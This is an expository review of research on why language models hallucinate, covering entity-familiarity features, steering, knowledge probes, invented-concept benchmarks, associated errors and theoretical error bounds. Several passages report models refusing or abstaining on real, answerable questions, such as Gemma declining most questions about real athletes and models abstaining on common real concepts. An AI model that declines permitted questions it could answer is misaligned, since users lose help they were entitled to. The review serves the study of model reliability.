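Lindsey and colleagues followed up earlier work on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had the 2- and 9-billion-weight versions complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

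They then looked for features that separate the two groups, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list of numbers at a token as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and each direction serves as a feature. They scored each feature *j* by

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where *f* is the share of names in a group that activate the feature at the name's last token. Reversing the subtraction gives a score for unknown names. They wanted features that worked for every kind of name, so they judged each one by its lowest score across the four categories.

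The best features were in the middle layers. One responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were active more often and the known-name features less often.

To see whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers added a feature's direction *d* to the model's internal numbers *x*, a technique called steering:

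$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

They set *α* to about twice the overall size of *x*, a large push. Steering the smaller chat model with the unknown-name feature made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Steering with the known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. When the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply. They had found these features in the base model, before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal rather than creating a new one.

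The features also affect recall. In the last of the three steps of recalling a fact, attention extracts the attribute from the name. In Gemma, the parts of attention that do this attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and steering with the known-name feature increased it. So a model that fails to recognise a name may be less able to retrieve what it has stored, as well as more likely to decline to answer.

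A model can recognise a name without having the right answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal of whether an older chat model, Gemma 2B, had the right answer, using only questions that it had tried to answer. One feature, measured just before the answer began, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In ordinary text, the feature responds to sentences about things nobody knows yet, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

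### Whether the model normally uses these features

Strongly steering a model with a feature can change its behaviour through mechanisms it doesn't ordinarily use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore re-tested the published features in the smaller Gemma 2 chat model. They confirmed that the features separate known from unknown names and that steering has a large effect. On 400 questions about unknown names, steering raised the share that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

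They then set the unknown-name feature to a value near the top of the range it reaches on ordinary questions. Refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. They also copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one. This reproduced about 12% of the difference in refusals, which could also be chance.

Another test used two names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, using the common name over the rare name raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. When Che and Li copied the model's whole internal state at the common name into the question with the rare name, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. Copying only the value of the known-name feature had no effect. The model's state at the name therefore contains something that helps it answer, but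 the help doesn't come from this one feature.

These results cover two features in one model, and a single feature could have little effect because others carry the same information. The results are still evidence against the simple idea that a model has a known-name switch. Lindsey and colleagues also needed unusually strong interventions, so there is similar reason to doubt their circuit for Claude.

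*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a study of four models, reports a related gap between detection and control. A signal inside a model perfectly separated fake names from real ones, but steering along that signal barely changed the model's behaviour. The gap was already there before fine-tuning.

Whether a model acts on recognition also depends on how its developers trained it. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) measured responses to Polish names in twelve models from four families, and found a signal separating real from invented names in every family. In Gemma-4-12B, steering along a familiarity direction raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%, and lowered it for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero. But the largest models from the other three families never refused in 1,600 answers each, even about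 invented people.

Gemma's refusals depended on the type of question as well as on familiarity. It declined between 52 and 64% of the time when asked about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time when asked about cities. A refusal may therefore reflect caution about a type of question more than a gap in what the model has stored.

### Predicting accuracy from a name

Recognition need not be all or nothing. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, asked how much a name's internal representation reveals about the number of questions a model will get right. They gave models the phrase "This document describes" followed by a name, and read the numbers at the name's last token from three layers about three-quarters of the way up. A small classifier called KEEN turned these numbers into a score between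 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

Here *z* is the average of the three lists of numbers after rescaling, *θ* is a set of learned weights, and *σ* maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained KEEN to predict the share of questions about each subject that the model answered correctly. They used 3,472 subjects, with an average of 5.3 questions each, and tested KEEN on subjects left out of training.

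In six models, scores from the best versions of KEEN had correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy. The correlations for the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page were only 0.25 to 0.32, so the representation contains information beyond how famous the subject is. KEEN's scores were also lower for names the model hedged about more often.

Gottesman and Geva then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia passages about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. Accuracy on these subjects rose by 0.16 on average and the KEEN score by 0.18, so the score rose with the model's knowledge. Accuracy on other subjects fell, while their scores barely moved. For 85 of them, average accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. The model recovered most of its accuracy when the researchers bypassed its later layers, so much of the information was still there.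 A model can therefore have a strong representation of a name and still fail to answer questions about it.

KEEN also can't show which facts a model is missing. It might predict that a model will be 55% accurate about Napoleon, but not that the model will fail when asked which military academy he attended. A score like this wouldn't help with the question about Karpathy, because the user needs one particular fact and the score only estimates the model's overall accuracy about him.

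### Testing recognition on invented concepts

A tester who asks a model about a real but obscure person has to check whether the answer is true. Asking about something that doesn't exist avoids this check, because any description of it is false. Jung and Gonen (2026) used this method in *PHANTOMBENCH* to test 23 models on subsets of a collection of 62,411 invented concepts, of which 36,901 are technical terms and the rest are names of events, works and places.

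They made the concepts by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then put it in place of "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". They kept only concepts with no match in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of text. They then asked models whether each concept exists, what it means, when it originated or where it is from. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained, for example by expressing doubt, asking for context or suggesting a different concept.

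On the full test, six widely used open models abstained an average of 84% of the time when asked whether a concept exists, but only 67% when asked what it means. The table shows how often four models abstained on a smaller set of invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? (%) | What does it mean? (%) | When did it originate? (%) | Where is it from? (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 74 | 99 | 96 |
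| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94 | 89 | 94 | 93 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67 | 13 | 31 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94 | 58 | 86 | 73 |

Jung and Gonen suggest that models invent more when a question presumes that its subject exists. That fits Gemma 3, which placed an imaginary "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York. It doesn't fit Llama 3.1, which abstained more often when asked for a date or place than when asked whether the term exists. The kind of answer a question calls for seems to matter too, since a vague definition can still sound right but a date has to be specific.

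Larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 49% of the questions about what a term means, compared with 74% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A high abstention rate is not always a good sign, because some of the models that abstained most on invented concepts were also more likely to abstain on common real ones. Of the 64 abstaining replies that the researchers read closely, 11 still contained false information about something related.

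Jung and Gonen also compared the invented concepts with real ones that were either common (at least 500 appearances in the text collection) or rare (at most 15). Across 64 combinations of eight models, four question types and two sets of concepts, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with the rate on rare ones, but only at 0.306 with the rate on common ones.

When models abstained, their replies were also similar for rare and invented concepts. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept exists but declined to give the date or place, sometimes because the question didn't apply. This is probably because a concept mentioned only a handful of times among trillions of tokens leaves barely more trace in the weights than one never mentioned, so neither produces much of a recognition signal. The study didn't examine the models' internals to check this.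 Its correlation also compares average rates, so it doesn't show that models will respond to any particular rare concept as they would to an invented one.

### How far the likeness to people goes

In Reder's arithmetic experiments, people tried to retrieve an answer to 23 # 14 because they had often seen the same numbers in 23 × 14. In the Karpathy error, a familiar name similarly prompted the model to give an answer it could not supply correctly. The forum post *Localising recognition* describes a closer parallel in the smallest version of GPT-2. It traces the recognition of familiar word pairs to one neuron and one attention head, and uses them to build a filter that lists pairs the model should recognise. The filter picks out real names such as "Tom Brady", but also "Pope Anna" and "Samsung Davis", which are unfamiliar combinations of familiar words.

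One limit to the likeness is how researchers define a known name. Reder's group could make a problem familiar while giving people little chance to learn its answer. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known only if the model answered questions about it correctly, so their features may track stored facts as well as exposure. Names that appear often in training text usually come with many facts, which makes exposure and stored facts hard to separate.

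Learning new facts can also make a model worse at recognising what it knows. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on additional facts and asked them to judge whether they could answer questions. All seven became more accurate, but in six the judgements became worse at separating the questions they got right from those they got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROC for these judgements fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance. After training, some models judged that they could not answer questions they got right, while larger ones tended to judge that they could answer questions they got wrong. The researchers borrow the term "feeling of knowing" from psychology, but say that their work doesn't validate Koriat's account of how the feeling arises in people.

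Claude's default refusal acts before the model has produced a sport or a paper title, whereas the early check that seems to fail in patients who confabulate acts on memories that have already surfaced. The refusal therefore doesn't prevent errors when the model recognises a well-known person and has plenty of facts about them but retrieves the wrong one.

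## Obama and Chicago: wrong answers recalled in the same way as right ones

Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, where he taught law and began his political career, but he was born in Honolulu. A language model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago may use the same association to answer correctly that he taught there and wrongly that he was born there. A default refusal for unfamiliar names can't prevent this kind of error.

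Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, use Obama and Chicago to illustrate a claim about models' internal states. They argue that these states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about a subject, and reveal little about whether the answer is true. (Their version has Obama studying in Chicago, though he actually studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

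### Blocking attention from the name

Cheang and colleagues tested two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on 12,293 unfinished sentences about people listed in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The missing ending was the person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, as in "The name of the father of [person] is". The researchers chose these facts because each has a single answer that is easy to check and hard to guess from surface cues.

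To find out how much an answer depended on the name, they blocked attention to the name's tokens and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token shifted. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}$$

Here *P(y)* is the normal probability of token *y*, *Q(y)* is its probability with attention blocked, and *M(y)* is the average of the two. The result is zero if blocking changes nothing, and largest if no token has a nonzero probability both with and without blocking.

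The researchers called an error "associated" if its shift was larger than the average shift for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Many right answers would also fall short of this threshold, so some of the unassociated errors probably depend on the name as much as many right answers do.

A large shift shows that the model used the name, but doesn't prove that it had stored something about the person. In the study by Saynova's group, however, blocking attention made little difference for invented people, so most guesses based on how a name sounds would probably count as unassociated.

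The table shows the results for LLaMA-3-8B. The researchers used monthly Wikipedia page views to sort people into three levels of popularity.

| | Right answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Least popular people (%) | 5 | 1 | 94 |
| Most popular people (%) | 52 | 14 | 34 |

Associated errors made up 16% of all errors in this dataset. The share was about one in 95 for the least popular people and nearly three in ten for the most popular. If users mostly ask about well-known people, associated errors will make up more than 16% of the mistakes they see.

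### Is the grouping circular?

Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by how much they depended on attention to the name, so associated errors depend on it by definition. They acknowledge this and offer evidence from two other interventions. They corrupted the model's internal numbers at the name's tokens, and separately at the last token of the sentence, one layer at a time. Both had a large effect on right answers and associated errors, and a much smaller effect on unassociated errors.

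This is only a partial answer, because the intervention at the name is not fully independent of the test that defined the groups. If attention carries information from the name to the end of the sentence, damaging that information at the name should affect the same answers as blocking its path to the end.

The similarity between the model's internal states helps distinguish unassociated errors from right answers, but it doesn't help with associated errors. By layer 25, the states at the last token had spread apart for both right answers and associated errors, with an average similarity of about 0.2 on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction. For unassociated errors the average was about 0.5, as if the model were giving much the same generic response whoever the sentence was about.

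Sorting the errors this way also doesn't show that associated errors are hard to detect. A model could depend on the name equally for right and wrong answers and still contain some other sign that an answer was wrong. Whether a classifier can find such a sign is a separate question, and a more important one for catching these errors.

### What detectors and refusal training pick up

The researchers trained classifiers to separate right answers from each kind of error, using 1,000 examples of each, and tested them on 200 more of each. Some classifiers used the model's internals, while two simpler scores used only the probability of the answer and the person's page views. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

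| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Internal state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

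Every signal worked well on unassociated errors. On associated errors, the probability of the answer and the page views were no better than chance. The best classifier beat chance, but at its middle setting it caught only 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of right answers. For unassociated errors, the figures were 87% and 7.5%. Sampling five answers to each question and checking whether they agreed gave an AUROC of about 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

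As with Koriat's deceptive questions, a good overall score can hide this weakness. A detector can still score well if most of the errors in its test are about obscure people.

Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the models to refuse questions they would get wrong. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated errors, with each wrong answer replaced by a refusal, and 1,000 right answers, left unchanged. This copy refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors. But it treated associated errors much like right answers, refusing 28% of new questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. A second copy, trained to refuse on associated errors, refused only 33% of new ones.

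These results come from testing two models, each with seven or eight billion weights, on four kinds of fact. A larger model might represent the difference more clearly, and a better classifier might find it. The study also didn't test the simplest approach, asking the model how confident it is.

### Choosing between Einstein and Witten

A model that gives a wrong but associated answer might still not know the right one. It might link Obama with Chicago and have nothing stored about Honolulu. To show that a model had the right fact and failed to use it, a tester has to ask for that fact separately.

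In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this with Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. They picked the most similar pairs from 9,090 Wikipedia-linked profiles. Gemini then wrote a description that broadly fit both scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one out.

One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had.

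They tested four commercial models, since superseded, each at two levels of written reasoning and without web search.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong choices (%) | Wrong choices where the model got both separate facts right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5 | 78 |
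| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.1 | 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3 | 53 |

Gemini's low error rate may partly reflect its role in writing the questions. In all four families, though, a large share of the wrong choices came from models that had answered both separate questions correctly. Models had both facts wrong in at most 5.5% of the wrong choices in any setting. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%.

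The separate questions are yes-or-no questions, so a model guessing blindly would get both right a quarter of the time. The last column therefore overstates how often the models knew both facts, especially for the weaker models. Knowing the facts still clearly helped, since Claude at its low setting chose wrongly on 19% of the questions where it got both facts right and on 40% of the rest.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to shortcuts that are common in training text. In their model, a prompt activates two competing paths, and

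$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_r}\cdot\frac{c_s}{c_r}$$

Here *π* is how often the association behind a path appears in training text, and *c* is the probability that the model gives a path's answer if it follows that path. The subscripts *s* and *r* stand for the shortcut and the right path. If the shortcut's association is much more common, the model gives the shortcut's answer.

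But this derivation assumes that the prompt favours neither path, which nearly assumes the conclusion, since the decisive fact is in the prompt. A looser version allows the prompt to strengthen or weaken each path by up to a factor of *B*. The shortcut then still dominates if its total frequency advantage exceeds *B*². Nobody outside the companies can measure these frequencies, so the experiment doesn't test the formula directly.

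### Fame does not explain the errors

The models do not seem to have relied on the simplest shortcut, which would be to choose the more famous scientist. The researchers scored fame from the views, length and external links of each person's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61% of the questions, but in only 45 to 57% of the errors, depending on the model and setting. GPT-5.2 at its high setting chose wrongly 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% when it was not. The other seven settings also had lower error rates when the wrong candidate was more famous.

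Hu and colleagues suggest that the pull comes from a link between a person and a particular award, institution or role. Questions where a model got only one of the two separate facts right give this some support. In every setting, the model erred more often when it had missed the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist than when it had missed the fact about the right one. GPT-5.2 at its high setting erred 46% of the time in the first case and 32% in the second.

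Associated errors are more common for popular people, but errors overall are less common. In LLaMA-3-8B, the total error rate fell from 95% for the least popular people to 48% for the most popular. There were also fewer errors on Scientist QA when one candidate was among the most famous 1% of scientists. Fame can reduce the total number of errors while making recall of the wrong association a larger share of those that remain.

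Cheang and colleagues could look inside their models, but didn't check whether a model that gave a wrong answer could have given the right one. Hu and colleagues made that check on larger models whose internals they could not see. Together, the studies give good reason to reject the idea that an error always means the model hasn't stored the right answer, and to doubt that a strong recall signal means the answer is true. They don't establish that the errors on Scientist QA arise in the way Cheang and colleagues describe.

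The closest available link between these findings is a test of error detectors on the open model Llama-3.1-8B as it answered Scientist QA. Three detectors that used the model's internal states had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66, and three based on uncertainty had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.58. A checker that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles reached 0.99. The checker had information the others lacked, so this isn't a fair comparison of methods, but it shows how much an outside source can help.

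### Certain and wrong, despite having the answer

A small change to the prompt can also make a model miss a question it normally answers correctly. For *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then put harmless text before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the other, which contains a few spelling mistakes, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a hard test.

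The researchers found that the added text produced errors on about 2 to 20% of the questions, depending on the model, the question set and the text. They measured the models' certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second choice, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40% of the errors were on the certain side of it.

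For example, when asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, a chat version of Mistral answered "Scholastic Inc". After the child's introduction, it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99. Rowling is strongly linked to the book, but as its author. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make it more confident in its errors. About a fifth of the original Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's had a probability of at least 0.9.

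Some of the "errors" are questionable, though. In one of the six published examples, a model was marked wrong for naming Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, a part she played in the 2018 remake. In another, "species richness" was marked wrong as the term for the number of species in an area, although it is the usual term. A model could reasonably be certain of both answers, so grading problems like these probably inflate the results.

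Simhi and colleagues argue that the certain errors aren't noise, because the same ones tended to recur under both introductions. Of all the certain errors Mistral made on one question set under either introduction, 28% appeared under both, compared with 5% for random selections of errors. That rules out pure chance, but questions with two defensible answers would also recur among the errors. The published version of the paper adds a method based on the model's internal states, which Simhi and colleagues report works better on these errors than existing methods, so internal states may still be of some use here. *HACK* (2025) also reports that methods for reducing errors can do well on average and still fail disproportionately on these errors.

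A later study looked at how close models came to giving the right answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probability a model gave to the first token of every accepted form of the right answer:

$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid Q)$$

*S* is the set of those first tokens and *Q* is the question. For a question about Saint Basil's Cathedral, a model split about half its probability among "Saint", "St" and another accepted beginning. The start of "Moscow" had a probability of 0.31, higher than any one of these, so the model gave the wrong answer.

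In nine chat models with 0.8 to 72 billion weights, the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2 in 16 to 47% of errors, and this share rose with model size. But in about 80% of these cases, the wrong answer started with the same token as the right one, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" counts towards Smith even if the model was going to answer Levine from the start, so it is weak evidence that the model nearly gave the right answer. The clearer cases, where the first token was also wrong, made up 3 to 10% of all errors.

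### Common facts crowding out rarer ones

In Scientist QA, the researchers could not see the training data that supposedly contained the shortcuts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) controlled the data in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* by training models from scratch. They use "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where a common fact suppresses a rarer one that shares some of its wording, an idea already present in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered with the politician Kim Jong Un because the country outweighed the word "singer".

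Their training data consisted of artificial sentences in competing groups. "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" illustrate the design. Both start with "Happy", and only the middle word shows which ending is right. If the first phrase is much more common, a model may continue "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The researchers varied how many times more common one group was, from 2 to 100 times, and measured

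$$R = \frac{P(\text{common ending} \mid \text{rare beginning})}{P(\text{common ending} \mid \text{common beginning})}$$

*R* is zero if the model never carries the common ending over to the rare phrase. It grew with the logarithm of the frequency ratio *r*:

$$R = \alpha \log\frac{r}{r_0}$$

where *α* and *r₀* are constants fitted to the data. Going from 2 to 20 times as common therefore adds as much to the error rate as going from 10 to 100 times. The rate rose in the same way with model size, and with the length of the whole prompt relative to the part that distinguishes the rare fact. A single distinguishing word in a long question is easier to lose.

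Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts written in ordinary language, and used the fitted curves to predict the models' error rates. The predictions were off by an average of 8% of the true rate, or about four percentage points if the true rate was 50%. That is a good fit, but the test used the same kind of deliberately unbalanced data, and the error rate can't keep rising in a straight line forever. The formula can't yet predict how often a chatbot will make such errors, because nobody can count every way of expressing a fact in ordinary training text.

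The frequency ratio compares competing statements, which is different from how often a name appears. A less famous scientist could still have one dominant association that crowds out the others, so overshadowing is compatible with the finding that fame doesn't explain the errors on Scientist QA. (How often a model must see a single fact to learn it at all is a separate problem.)

Overshadowing also suggests a remedy. If removing "singer" from the question barely changes a model's probabilities, the model is probably ignoring the word. Zhang and colleagues look for such words by masking parts of the prompt, then adjust the score of each possible next token *y*:

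$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

*X* is the full prompt and *X′* is the prompt with the word masked. Subtracting the second term favours tokens that depend on the neglected word. On a test where a model must finish a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word, the method raised the accuracy of a small Llama 2 chat model from 28.8% to 41.9%. The model still got most of the proverbs wrong, and the method worked less well as the imbalance in the training data grew.

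## Birthdays: why facts seen rarely in training are guessed

Some facts have no common wrong answer competing with them but are simply rare, and may appear in the training data once or not at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as their main example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

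Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so learning a million of them doesn't help a model guess another. Kalai and colleagues call facts like these arbitrary.

A model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, but some other errors have causes that a better model can overcome. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

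### From judging statements to making them

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often a base model makes false statements. A base model is one that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only repeating passages from error-free training text, but it would then be poor at predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards.

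The proof connects making statements with judging them. Take all the plausible statements a model could make, and divide them into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Assume that the training text contains only valid statements. The model gives each statement *x* a probability $\hat{p}(x)$, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(E)$$

Now imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random from *E*. The task is to label each one valid or not. Any language model can take this test if the tester counts a statement as accepted when its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Write err_iiv for the share of statements that get the wrong label ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). Then

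$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The fraction is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures calibration in a narrow sense, as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training distribution those statements make up. If a model gets 10% of the labels wrong and the two corrections are negligible, at least 20% of what it generates will be false.

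The factor of two arises because errors and valid statements each make up half of the test. Suppose the model accepts a share *f* of all possible errors. Each has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates them with a total probability of at least *f*, but accepting them adds only *f*/2 to the share of wrong labels. Suppose the model also rejects valid statements that make up a share *g* of the training distribution, which adds *g*/2. A calibrated model gives a total probability of about *g* to everything it rejects. Very little of this can go to valid statements, since each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so most of it goes to errors.

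Kalai and colleagues also explain why *δ* should be small after pretraining. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling that probability down or up would improve its predictions, so training tends to reduce *δ*.

### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts, the base model's minimum error rate depends on how many of them appear exactly once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call these facts singletons and define the singleton rate as their number divided by *N*, the number of training examples. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else, the singleton rate is 20%, and the base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

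The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, whose method I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. By Turing's estimate, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet in the notebook. In the same way, many birthdays that appear only once in the training data suggest that many future questions will be about people whose birthdays never appear in it. For these people, a guess has one chance in 365 of being right.

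An ideal learner would remember every fact it saw once, and its errors would be about people who weren't in its training data, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model forgets facts it saw once. The 20% is also a share of questions rather than of people. It assumes that each person is asked about as often as they are mentioned in the training data, where a few celebrities may account for most of the mentions.

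The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the singleton rate and |*E_c*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for a birthday. The third term matters a lot in small datasets. With a singleton rate of 20%, a million training examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8%. With 100 million examples it is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated learner can do almost as well as the limit allows, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in the larger case.

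The theorem assumes that training text contains no mistakes and that there is only one way to state a birthday. Neither is true of real text, which should add errors. The result is also limited because the theorem treats right answers as random and unrelated to each other, but a model can often guess a birthplace from a name. Nor does it cover errors about famous people whose facts appear many times in the training text, such as saying Obama was born in Chicago.

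The most important assumption is that the base model is calibrated. It could avoid errors by declining every question about an unfamiliar person, but its output would stop resembling its training text, where people usually state a date, and *δ* would be large. A large *δ* is acceptable in later training. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the popular conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

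### How many exposures a fact needs

The theorem allows for a learner that remembers everything it has seen once. Real models remember much less reliably, so they may also guess facts that appear two or five times in training.

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that existing models answered questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned the people or things involved. Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern that year on a question set called PopQA, using Wikipedia page views rather than document counts. Allen-Zhu and Li instead trained models on artificial data in which they controlled every repetition, and reported near-perfect memorisation after 1,000 exposures. Learning looked considerably slower in the studies of natural text. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests this may be because a document can mention a person without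 stating the fact in question, so counting mentions overstates exposures to the fact.

That study also trained small models, with 360 million weights, on text containing invented facts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) tested models' recall of biographies inserted into their training text. With natural text, models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures. The two studies used different models and tests, so their figures don't give a universal threshold, but in both, reliable learning took far more than one exposure.

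The number also depends on how developers train the model. *What the Loss Curve Misses* compared ordinary training, which uses 16-bit numbers, with a cheaper method that uses 4-bit numbers. By the end of training on natural text, recall of facts seen about 32 times was 17 percentage points lower with the cheaper method. Developers usually track a model's progress by measuring how well it predicts a held-out sample of text. In this study, that sample contained none of the inserted biographies, so it could not directly show the loss of rare facts, and a developer using the cheaper method could fail to notice it.

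How often a fact appears in training doesn't determine whether a model will know it. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with about a billion weights on PopQA every 20,000 training steps. The model recalled frequent facts better overall, but it forgot some that had appeared more than 1,000 times (5.2%) and learned some that had appeared 10 times or fewer (8%). A fact counted as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, so some of the rare facts may have been lucky guesses. Forgetting is a normal part of training, though. Earlier work that *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews describes learning as a series of small updates that fade unless the fact comes up again.

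### Repetition and varied wording

A model that has seen a fact many times in only one sentence may be able to finish that sentence but do little else with the fact. In *Facts in Stats*, researchers pretrained a model on artificial statements and then taught it to answer questions. The model could answer questions about a fact only if it had seen the fact in several sentence patterns during pretraining. More paraphrases markedly improved its recall.

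*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that had already finished pretraining. The researchers taught new facts to two versions of Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion weights, then asked questions that required the models to apply a fact, combine it with another, or reason about what would follow if it were different. For example, two people's birthdays can be combined to work out who is older.

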